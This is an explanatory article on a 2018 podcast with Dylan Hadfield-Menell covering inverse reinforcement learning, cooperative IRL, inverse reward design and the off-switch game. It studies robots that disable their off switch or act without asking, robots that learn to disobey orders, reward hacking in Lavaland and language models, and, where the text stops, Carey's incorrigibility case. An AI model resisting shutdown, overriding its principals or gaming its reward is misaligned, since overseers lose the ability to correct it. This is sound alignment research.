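# Dylan Hadfield-Menell on inverse reinforcement learning, CIRL and the off-switch game (Future of Life Institute podcast, 2018)

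## What was the interview about, and what is inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out what someone is trying to achieve from how they behave. Roboticists use it to train machines from demonstrations, and economists use a closely related method to predict how people will react to something like a new car tax. AI safety researchers study it because a machine might use it to learn a goal that nobody knows how to write down. IRL was the subject of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), the first episode of the AI Alignment Podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies.

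Lucas Perry, who worked on AI and nuclear risk at the Future of Life Institute, interviewed Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who was then in the fifth year of a PhD at UC Berkeley, where his advisers were Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. The institute's page for the episode is dated 4 April 2018, while a feed of the podcast gives 25 April. Hadfield-Menell started out in robotics but changed direction after one of his advisers came back from a sabbatical talking about value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. By 2018 he had worked on little else for about three years. He is now an associate professor at MIT and runs its Algorithmic Alignment Group, according to Boston University's profile page *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*.

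The interview covered four of his papers, which share the idea that a machine should be unsure of its goal and learn it from people. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot. *The Off-Switch Game* and *Should Robots be Obedient?* explore when such a robot would let people overrule it. *Inverse Reward Design* applies the same reasoning to goals that engineers write by hand.

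### A goal from outside

The standard mathematical description of decision-making over time is the Markov decision process. It has states (for a delivery robot, where it is and how much charge it has left), actions, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. It also has a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ a little below 1. To find it, one computes for every state s and action a the value of taking a now and choosing well ever after:

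Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the best Q in the next state)

The best policy then takes whichever action has the highest Q. Reinforcement learning is a way of approximating this by trial and error.

Most of this describes the world and what the robot can do in it, but somebody has to supply the reward, and the mathematics doesn't specify how. Hadfield-Menell thought leaving this out had been a reasonable simplification for making progress, but that it had also "put blinders on the field", and he called the trouble with badly specified objectives "a bug in the theory". The simplification does no harm in chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, borrow a harder example from Paul Christiano and colleagues, who wanted a robot to scramble an egg. It is far from obvious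 what number to attach to each stage of a half-scrambled egg.

IRL reverses the calculation in reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem as using measurements of an agent's behaviour over time to "determine the reward function being optimized". They had two uses in mind: modelling how people and animals learn, and giving a machine the inferred reward so that it could do the task itself.

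They also saw that the problem has too many solutions. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so a reward of zero is consistent with any behaviour. You can also take any function h of the state and add to the reward γ times the expected h of the next state, minus the h of the current one. Over a whole run these additions cancel, apart from a term fixed by the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. An observer who watches the agent in one environment can't tell the original reward from the modified one, but the two can have different best policies in another environment. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that has learned its reward from city traffic and fails on country roads. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that watching the agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. But proofs of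 this kind assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into choices, which is the hard part when the agent is a person.

Perry opened by suggesting that safety researchers see IRL as "an empirical means of conquering descriptive ethics", a way to get a clear account of what someone values. Hadfield-Menell accepted that as one way to put it, but described IRL as behaviour modelling that assumes the agent has a goal. Every learning method needs some assumption to generalise from its data to new cases, and this one leads to a particular kind of generalisation.

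Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues that shows the kind he means. The team trained a simulated four-legged "ant" either to imitate expert movement or to maximize a reward inferred from that movement. When they then disabled two of the legs, the imitator failed completely. The ant trained on the inferred reward could develop a new crawling gait, because the reward still applied after the old movements stopped working.

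That is good evidence for Hadfield-Menell's reading but weak evidence for Perry's, because a reward function can predict what someone will do in a new setting without being what they value. I doubt Hadfield-Menell could keep to the modest version, though.

Hadfield-Menell told Perry that his research always ends in taking actions to help someone, and a robot that helps needs to know the person's real preferences. Predicting the person's movements well may not reveal those preferences.

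### One choice, worked through

People make mistakes, so IRL researchers rarely assume that they choose perfectly. Researchers usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often than worse ones and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and their choices get closer to perfect as β grows.

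Suppose a robot watches a commuter who can cut across wet grass or take the longer path. It considers two reward functions, one for a person who cares mainly about time and one for a person who cares mainly about dry shoes, and gives each a probability of 50%. With β = 1 and some made-up values, the formula gives these chances:

| If the commuter cares about | Value of grass | Value of path | Chance of grass | Chance of path |
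|---|---|---|---|---|
| time | 2 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| dry shoes | 0 | 2 | 12% | 88% |

The commuter takes the path. By Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies each prior probability by the chance of that choice and rescales. The new probability of "dry shoes" is 0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27), or about 77%. This result depends heavily on how reliable the robot assumes the person is. If it had assumed a more reliable person, with β = 3, the same choice would have raised the probability to 95%. With β = 0, it would have learned nothing.

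The papers from the interview use β in opposite directions. *The Off-Switch Game* divides the value by β, so a high β means more error, while *Inverse Reward Design* multiplies the value by β, so a high β means less error. Later authors also differ. Rawat and Rust divide by a parameter σ and use β for the discount factor, while Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) multiply by β in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*.

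Noisy rationality is a crude model, but it has done well in practice. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, and it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths they had held back for testing. Economists had arrived at the same formula much earlier, but they interpret it differently, and the data can fit both interpretations equally well. An IRL researcher may see a driver's odd turn as an error, while an economist attributes it to something the driver knew and the observer didn't.

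### Preferences or mistakes?

If the commuter is in a hurry but wrongly believes that the grass is closed, they will take the path every day. After five days, the robot will be 99.7% sure that they care about dry shoes. Because the commuter's error is systematic rather than random, more observations make it look more like a preference instead of averaging it out.

Rohin Shah, who worked on this problem as a student at Berkeley, described the oddity on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. Under a noisy-rationality model, he said, the true reward fits the person's behavior only if they flip a coin each time and it always comes up tails. A reward that makes the mistake a good idea fits the data more easily. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a month before a deadline, expects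 to need two weeks, and misses it after several late nights. An observer who expects only random error can't tell whether the student underestimated the work. An observer who assumes the wrong bias may do worse and conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

Hadfield-Menell told Perry that IRL "at face value" has no proper way to model irrationality, and that this was probably the main technical problem on his mind.

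A few months before the interview, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Whatever the reward function, the planner could be one that ignores it and always outputs the observed behaviour. So even perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every state doesn't narrow down the reward function.

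The obvious reply is that such planners are absurd, and that a sensible observer would prefer a simpler explanation. Most of the paper is an answer to that reply. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward together. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any can be:

- the person wants nothing, and just behaves this way;
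- the person gets reward for doing exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational;
- the person gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do, and is perfectly *irrational*.

Worse, flipping the sign of both parts of the true explanation gives you a person who hates everything they seem to like and is systematically bad at avoiding it. This explanation is about as simple as the true one and predicts the same behaviour.

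The one-line theorem is beyond dispute, but the claims about simplicity depend on choosing a "reasonable" programming language. The claim that the true explanation is markedly more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture. The authors support it by pointing to how much detail a real account of human bias would need, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The sign-flip argument doesn't need this conjecture, and it is enough to show that we can't rely on simplicity alone to find the right reward.

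If you use IRL only to predict behaviour in settings you have already covered, it doesn't matter which explanation you pick, but it matters a great deal if you want to know what the person values or to help them. You then have to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake that observation can't supply. They saw "no reason for despair", since people judge one another's mistakes every day and must already share such assumptions.

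Shah and colleagues tried to find out how little they could assume and still infer what a person wants from their behaviour. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions: that the person is close to optimal, or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. In the second case, a neural network first learns how the person plans, including their biases, from the tasks with known rewards. The researchers then freeze the network and search for the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour in the other tasks.

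They tested this on simulated people moving around a grid, who were variously short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. Shah said on AXRP that with no extra assumption, the inferred rewards were close to worthless, and a planner that pursued them earned about zero on average. The assumptions helped, and learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and that loss outweighed the gain. They recommended a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in known biases. By the time of the podcast, Shah had grown more positive about noisy rationality as a default, since it at least gives every action some probability and makes better actions more likely.

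Modest assumptions get around the impossibility result in principle, but in 2019 their benefits did not yet outweigh their drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell had described a similar trade-off to Perry. The more you assume about how people produce their behaviour, the faster a system learns, but the more likely it is to make an error it can't recover from. He wanted to make as few assumptions as possible, though Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that some are necessary.

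Irrationality can sometimes help the observer learn what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whatever they want, so their choice reveals nothing. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to head for the reward they prefer. This reveals their preference only if the observer knows about the optimism.

### The problem in 2025 and 2026

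IRL is now used at a much larger scale than in 2018. Google researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips in Google Maps, and improved the quality of its suggested routes by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application. But their survey found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, even though people are clearly not perfect optimisers, since chess programs can beat all of them.

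The limited progress so far tends to come from fixing one unknown to find the other. Axel Anderson and colleagues (2025) studied the serves of professional tennis players, who we can safely assume want to win the game. With the reward fixed, they could infer what players believed about their serves, and they concluded that distorted beliefs explained the players' poor choices. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) likewise estimates the bias itself, where standard IRL would assume optimal behaviour plus noise. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, including Russell, studied people who are still learning, a case Hadfield-Menell had raised in the interview. They proved that under weak assumptions an observer can learn which action is best for such a person but not the full reward behind it.

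The difficulty also arises outside IRL. Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns from their choices. As *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) points out, this method also assumes that people state their preferences rationally and in line with their long-term aims, although the order and framing of the options can sway them.

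## How can a robot learn a goal that nobody can write down correctly?

In their paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had two objections to using ordinary IRL to build a helpful machine.

The first is that the robot shouldn't adopt the person's reward as its own. A robot that watches someone's mornings can learn that they want coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself. In Hadfield-Menell's example on AXRP in 2021, a robot that makes this mistake washes its own face and then tries to drink the coffee. A helpful robot would make the coffee while the person is washing. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the constant aim of maximizing the *person's* reward, whatever that turns out to be.

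The second, more fundamental objection is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, and efficient behaviour is often poor teaching. Someone making a quick cup of coffee won't show the robot where the spare supplies are, or what to do about a pot left on the hot plate. They might well do both if they knew the robot would be making the coffee from then on. Standard IRL doesn't account for this kind of teaching, or for questions the robot might ask, such as what a button does.

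### A game with one reward

A CIRL game adds a second player to the Markov decision process. The person and the robot each have a set of actions, and the next state depends on what both of them do. The reward is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's action, and θ stands for what the person wants. At the start, θ is drawn at random from a distribution both players know, but only the person sees the result. From then on, they see each other's actions and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward.

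Because the robot and the person share the same reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the person gains by teaching it. Nobody has to add a bonus for teaching or for asking questions. The person will accept a small loss now if the robot learns something from it that is worth more later.

Games between partners who know different things are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player may have to reason about everything the other has seen. In CIRL, the only private information is θ, which never changes. This let Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator who doesn't know θ. On each turn, the coordinator picks an action for the robot and a rule for the person, such as "make tomatoes if you want soup, and bread if you want a sandwich". The result is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem for a single agent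 that can't see the whole state. The robot can therefore play optimally by tracking only the visible state and its belief about θ, without remembering how it arrived at that belief.

### Paperclips and staples

In the paper's example, a person first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts by treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The robot's move is the last, so there is nothing left to learn, and it does best by acting as if θ were equal to its average under the robot's belief.

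An expert of the kind IRL assumes makes whatever is worth most right now, which is two staples for any θ below 0.5. A robot that sees two staples concludes that θ lies somewhere between 0 and 0.5, takes the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. That's a good choice for most such people but a bad one for someone with θ = 0.49, who barely prefers staples:

| Person makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
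|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.08 |

By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 but gains 4.1 because the robot then makes a better choice. For any θ, the three totals are 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. One of each is therefore best when neither of the other totals exceeds 51, which is true for θ from 41/92 to 51/92, or roughly 0.446 to 0.554. The IRL expert would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

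This proves that expert demonstrations can be the wrong way to teach, even when the robot expects an expert. But the effect is small here. Teaching improves the total for about 11% of possible people, and it raises the average only from 69 to about 69.3.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a demonstrator steered a robot around a grid, after which the robot started from a random square and acted alone. The reward depended on how close the robot was to certain points, with either 3 or 10 features. The researchers drew 500 sets of reward weights and compared two demonstrations for each. The expert demonstrator collected as much reward as possible. The instructive one chose the path τ that maximized

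φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) adds up the features along the path, φ_θ is what the robot would expect to see from someone with reward θ, and η sets how much weight teaching gets relative to reward. In the illustrated example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The instructive path also visited a second good area.

Instructive demonstrations scored best on every measure, with both 3 and 10 features. One measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate of the reward instead of the true one. Regret was lowest when the robot expected the demonstrator to be moderately reliable. If it expected perfection, too many different rewards fit the same path, and if it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing.

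No people took part, and the simulated teacher knew exactly how its pupil learned. The authors pointed out a similar weakness in the theory. An optimal pair of policies is the best two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the person learned θ, and the authors called programming both players this way "clearly infeasible in reality".

On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described a person and a robot agreeing on a code in which left and right turns in a maze spell out the reward in binary. The code could convey any goal, but a small decoding error might make the robot pursue the opposite of what the person wanted. Showing the robot how to solve the maze conveys less, but the robot can still roughly understand the goal from a clumsy demonstration.

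### From two recipes to Minecraft

Solving these games also takes a lot of computation. The imaginary coordinator must choose among all possible rules for the person, and with 3 actions and 6 possible goals there are already 3⁶ = 729 of them. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) showed that because the person knows θ, a planner can work out the person's best reply to each robot plan directly and ignore all the other rules.

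They tested the idea on a cooking game in which the robot has to work out which recipe the person wants. With three recipes, the new method cut the solving time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four or more, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than half a second. Some solutions used surprising signals. A person who wanted soup would start on the tomatoes, and one who wanted a sandwich would do nothing for a turn. Waiting wasted a turn, but it let the robot infer that the person didn't want soup. The CIRL pairs always made the right dish, while IRL pairs failed up to half the time.

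The problem with six recipes is tiny compared with the one in *AssistanceZero* (2025). Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues built an assistant that helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. The assistant earns 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong one. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

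In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the player will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the Go and chess program, uses these predictions to choose the assistant's moves. Working with a simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. The players were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero would remove similar ones.

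In 2018 Hadfield-Menell told Perry in the Future of Life Institute interview that systems which explicitly track a belief about preferences were very hard to build at scale. He said systems that form such beliefs on their own, as a means to their goals, would scale more easily but be much harder to trust. AssistanceZero is somewhere in between, since it learns its beliefs from data but you can still read off its prediction of the house. It also leaves out the part of the original game where the human works out how best to teach. Laidlaw and colleagues instead fixed their model of the player in advance, using 18 recorded sessions with five people, and trained the assistant as the best reply to it.

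They suggested treating chat messages as moves in the same kind of game. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) has since applied a similar idea to language models. Its assistant, REVOIR, keeps a short list of weighted guesses about what the user means and asks a question only if the likely improvement in its help outweighs the burden of asking. On a set of household planning tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct it afterwards, it often acted without asking. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned. However, the users were simulated by language models, and REVOIR looks only one step ahead because exact planning is still intractable.

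Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identified a class of games that a robot can solve exactly because one well-chosen action reveals the goal. They also found a sharper version of the second objection to IRL. Suppose a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. Placing the next block at the side is the only efficient move for shape A, while shape B allows either the side or the top. If the robot gives A a probability b and then sees the person place a block at the side, plain IRL raises the probability of A to at most 2b/(1 + b). For b = 0.3 this limit is 46%, so the robot keeps building B however clearly the person tries to signal A. A robot that expects to be taught can reason that someone who wanted B would have used the top, and switch to A.

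The coordination problem has had less attention. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a person and an assistant who play many rounds and learn as they go, with no prior agreement. They proved that the pair can learn to earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. But the result assumes that the person follows a prescribed learning algorithm and that the assistant sees the reward after every round. A real assistant often can't see how well it has done, which is much of why the problem is hard.

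### Goodhart's law

Engineers often write a reward function by hand, which runs into Goodhart's law. As Hadfield-Menell told Perry, "once a metric becomes an objective, it ceases to become a good metric". Perry gave the example of test scores, which are a useful measure of intelligence as long as nobody is trying to raise them. A school that optimizes for scores won't necessarily produce more intelligent students. Hadfield-Menell thought that any objective you could program directly would only be correlated with what you really want, and that a powerful optimizer would find the cases where the two differ. He pointed to YouTube's recommendations, which were optimized for engagement and ended up favouring radical videos because people found them engaging.

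The same thing happens when developers train language models on a score that stands in for quality. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high score reflects real quality early in training, but further optimization pushes the model towards unfamiliar kinds of output, where superficial features can earn a high score even when the quality is poor.

### Reading a reward function as evidence

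*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat its written reward as a clue to what the designer wanted. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice is programming a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt and grass, so she writes a reward that favours dirt and penalizes grass. She doesn't think of lava, so a robot that takes her reward literally has no reason to avoid it.

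The central assumption of IRD is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour *in the environment they had in mind*. Suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w*, and that the designer writes weights w̃. Let φ̃ be the average features of the robot's behaviour when it pursues w̃ in the training environment. Then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

This is noisy rationality again, applied to the act of writing a reward. Bayes' rule turns it around:

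P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

P(w*) is the robot's prior belief, and Z(w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written. Each term requires solving a planning problem, so the researchers had to approximate the sum. In one approximation, the robot works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, pretends it saw a person behave that way, and runs ordinary IRL.

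The formula shows why Alice's robot should be unsure about lava in particular. The product w*·φ̃ multiplies the weight of each terrain by how much of it the robot crosses. The training environment has no lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero and drops out of both this product and Z. Alice's reward therefore gives the robot no information about lava, though it gives a good deal about grass.

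The robot still has to decide how to act under this uncertainty. Say it considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely, and the short route to the target crosses one lava square but saves two steps worth 1 each. Compared with the detour, the short route is worth −8, +2 or +12. The average is +2, so a robot that plans on the average walks into the lava, as it would if it were certain that lava was harmless. A robot that plans for the worst case values the short route at −8 and takes the detour.

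Planning on the average was the right policy in the paperclip game, so worst-case planning doesn't follow from CIRL. A more pessimistic prior could have the same effect. If the robot gave −10 a probability of 50% and the other two weights 25% each, the short route would average −0.5, and even a robot that plans on the average would go around.

Worst-case planning also depends on the baseline. If you take the short route as the baseline, the detour is worth +8, −2 or −12. The worst case is −12, where lava is worth +10 and the detour misses it, so the same rule now sends the robot through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew about this problem and tried several baselines. The robot's average behaviour in training worked best, but they expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

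### Lavaland

They tested IRD in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot could recognize lava, but its designer had never had a reason to give lava a weight in the reward. A second version modelled reward hacking, in which a robot exploits a loophole in its reward. Two sensors agreed about every terrain in training, but in the test one mistook lava for grass and the other mistook it for the target.

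In the harder versions, the robot had no lava indicator, only 50 numbers describing each square. The designer either fitted a reward to these numbers directly or first trained a classifier to recognize dirt, grass and the target. Robots that combined IRD with worst-case planning touched lava in fewer runs than robots that took the reward literally, and the method helped with both side effects and reward hacking. The classifier version was much harder for every robot, because a classifier that has never seen lava may well label it as the target.

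This result is encouraging, but it comes from a toy world with simulated designers, and "Inverse Reward Design" openly acknowledges its limits. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. The rewards were linear, and the robot can't infer a true reward that its prior leaves out. Inference also required solving planning problems, a bottleneck that would get worse in complex environments. The model treats designers' mistakes as random, but real designers may repeat the same mistake.

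They preferred to handle the pot of gold by asking the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) worked out how to choose the questions. In their example, Alice wants a program to buy flights, and would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, and never notices that she forgot about overnight flights. Plain IRD can learn only that the $7 flight was best. The active version asks her to choose between two rewards: one would buy a $6 overnight flight, the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but by choosing the second reward she shows that she minds flying overnight. In simulations, even randomly chosen questions of this kind beat plain IRD after as few as five answers.

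More recent work has kept the worst-case planning but dropped the inference about the designer. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy and assume that the written reward has a known correlation r with the true one in the situations which that policy visits. They then train a new policy against the worst reward that fits this assumption. This comes down to maximizing

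r × E[proxy] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E[proxy]²)

where E[proxy] is the new policy's average score on the written reward, rescaled so that the reference policy averages 0 with a variance of 1. χ² measures how far the new policy strays from the situations that the reference policy visits. If r is 1, the penalty disappears and the robot can trust the written reward completely. As r falls, straying costs more.

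The method doesn't need linear rewards, and in five test environments it had better worst-case results than an earlier method that also penalized straying from the reference policy. The pot of gold is still a problem, though, because the correlation gives no information about places the reference policy never goes. The worst case there can be arbitrarily bad, so the robot has to stay away.

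## When would a robot let a person switch it off?

A robot built to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't fetch the coffee once it's off. It would have this reason even without a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks whether a robot that is unsure of its goal would have the same reason, and when such a robot would be corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off.

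In their game, the robot is considering an action and has three possible moves:

- act at once, for example by disabling the switch first;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

As in CIRL, the robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows what a given action is worth. Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, a rational person will allow the action when it's good and switch the robot off when it's bad, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average. So the robot should wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

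Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If U is the value of the action, waiting for a rational person is worth the average of max(U, 0), while the better of the other two moves is worth the larger of 0 and the average of U. Waiting is never worse, and it is better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Even a robot that was 98% sure the action was good would gain by waiting, which would be worth 9.8, compared with 9.4 for acting.

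This works only because the person's decision depends on U. If lightning cut the robot's power half the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth 2 and the robot would do better to act immediately.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hadfield-Menell gave two "nice simple necessary conditions" for a robot to want to let a person switch it off: the robot must be uncertain about its objective, and it must believe that the person is perfectly rational. According to the theorem in "The Off-Switch Game", the two conditions are sufficient together, as long as the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. But only the uncertainty is necessary, because an uncertain robot may well wait for someone who makes mistakes. A robot that is already certain gains nothing by waiting, and it avoids a loss only if the person is perfectly rational, because the person's mistakes can only make things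 worse.

### People who make mistakes

If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e, or 8 − 12e. This is more than 4 as long as e is below 1/3. Hadfield-Menell was right when he told Perry that even a small amount of irrationality breaks the guarantee, but this robot would still wait for someone who was wrong 30% of the time.

A more confident robot has less reason to wait. At 98% confidence, waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2e and acting is worth 9.4, so the robot waits only if e is below about 0.04. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is nearly certain about what it should do and the toddler is likely to get it wrong, so it would be irresponsible for the car to give the toddler an off switch.

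A robot can become this confident quickly. Suppose the person is wrong 10% of the time and the robot, still 80% confident, asks once. If they approve, Bayes' rule raises its confidence to 97%, and the highest error rate at which it will still ask falls to about 5%. The person's error rate is now above that limit, so the robot will act without asking the next time the same choice comes up. This is why Hadfield-Menell expected a robot's deference to fade as it learns.

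The paper also has a more general formula. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² × (average slope of approval) − |μ| × (chance of being overruled)

The slope measures how much more likely the person is to approve as the action gets better. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled its best guess at random. The robot does better by waiting when it is very unsure and the person's decisions track the action's true value.

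Making the robot so unsure that it always asks would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that received a noisy estimate of a customer's preferences. The customer did best when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. More uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait, but it served the customer less well, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

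In the interview, Hadfield-Menell suggested aiming to underestimate people's rationality slightly. This makes sense while the robot is learning, because it will draw weaker conclusions from what people do and stay uncertain for longer. But it can backfire when the robot is deciding whether to let a person switch it off. If the robot at 80% believed the person was wrong 40% of the time, it would value waiting at 3.2 and act without asking, even if the person was wrong only 10% of the time.

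### Should it do as it's told?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates many rounds in which a noisily rational person orders one of ten actions and the robot decides whether to obey. The value of an action is a weighted sum of ten features, and only the person knows the weights. One robot always obeys, while another uses IRL to estimate the weights from all the orders so far and then takes the action that scores best under that estimate.

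If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model of them is correct, the best possible learning robot does better than the obedient one, but only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it obeys less and less, until it follows an order only when the order is the best choice. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn.

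The results changed when Milli and colleagues gave the robot the wrong list of features. A robot whose list was missing features disobeyed more than it should and could do worse than the robot that always obeyed. A robot whose list included irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the correct list, and it still eventually learned to do as well as possible.

Suppose a car scores routes only by speed and can take a slow, a medium or a fast one. Whatever weight it gives to speed, either the slow or the fast route scores highest, so an order to take the medium route always looks like a mistake. If the medium route has the best view, a car that also scored scenery could make sense of the order and obey it. Extra features give the robot more ways to explain an order as something the person really wants. With too few features, it also becomes confident about the weights too soon.

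Milli and colleagues proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it could have explained each one if that order had been the first it received. If it often couldn't, its list of features is probably too short, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary learner when features were missing and just as well when they weren't. The researchers concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make robots err on the side of obedience.

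Hadfield-Menell thought this was a strong argument for corrigibility. Obedience in theory lowers the value a robot can provide, but in practice nobody can list everything people care about, so a robot working from a partial list should listen to people more than it calculates it should.

Perry asked whether a system could be too obedient. Hadfield-Menell's first example was Clippy, the animated paperclip that Microsoft added to Word in the 1990s. Clippy always went away if you said no, but it offered help so often that it became a joke. The off-switch game doesn't account for this annoyance. If the annoyance of a question came to more than 4, the robot in the running example should act without asking, even with a perfectly rational person. Perry thought that too many questions were a minor problem compared with a catastrophe. Hadfield-Menell agreed, but added that companies have to sell their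 products, and that a system can be "too corrigible for the market".

His other example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the tweets people sent it. Users of the message board 4chan noticed how suggestible it was and organized a successful campaign to radicalize it. Tay's problem was that it responded to anyone. To prevent this, a designer has to limit how much control users have.

### A sign error

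*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a more serious fault than a missing feature. In its game, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so that the robot reads the −50 as +54.

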